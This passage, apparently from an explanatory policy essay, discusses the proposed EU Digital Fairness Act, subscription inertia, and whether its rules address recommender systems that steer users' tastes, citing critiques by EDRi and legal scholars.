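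An off switch for autoplay would not change the recommender's objective, but rules on subscriptions could affect it indirectly. Einav and colleagues attribute much subscription revenue to inertia, so a company that could no longer rely on forgetful customers would have to earn more of its customer lifetime value from people who want to stay. It would then have a stronger reason to satisfy them, but could still do so by changing what they want.

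The Commission estimates in its impact assessment that the proposal could prevent €13.7 billion a year in harm to consumers, including the value of lost time. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), a policy adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights, credits the proposal with several advances, including new prohibitions on manipulative design, but argues that it still leaves too much of the work to users. The Commission made a similar complaint about Meta in July, when it found that people could easily dismiss the company's time-management tools and that parental controls required time and technical skill from parents.

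The objection is even stronger for steering than for infinite scroll. A user can see that a page never ends and decide to switch off infinite scroll, but Ben cannot see that the site showed him ten B videos because of how they would change his tastes. By the time he might look for a way to switch off the steering, he may no longer want to.

In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (2026), Sibony, Esposito and two other legal scholars welcome significant advances in the proposal but question its scope, its coherence and whether it can protect people effectively. They also say that parts of the text need clarification or substantial improvement. Parliament and the Council can still change the proposal, and could add rules on what recommenders optimize.
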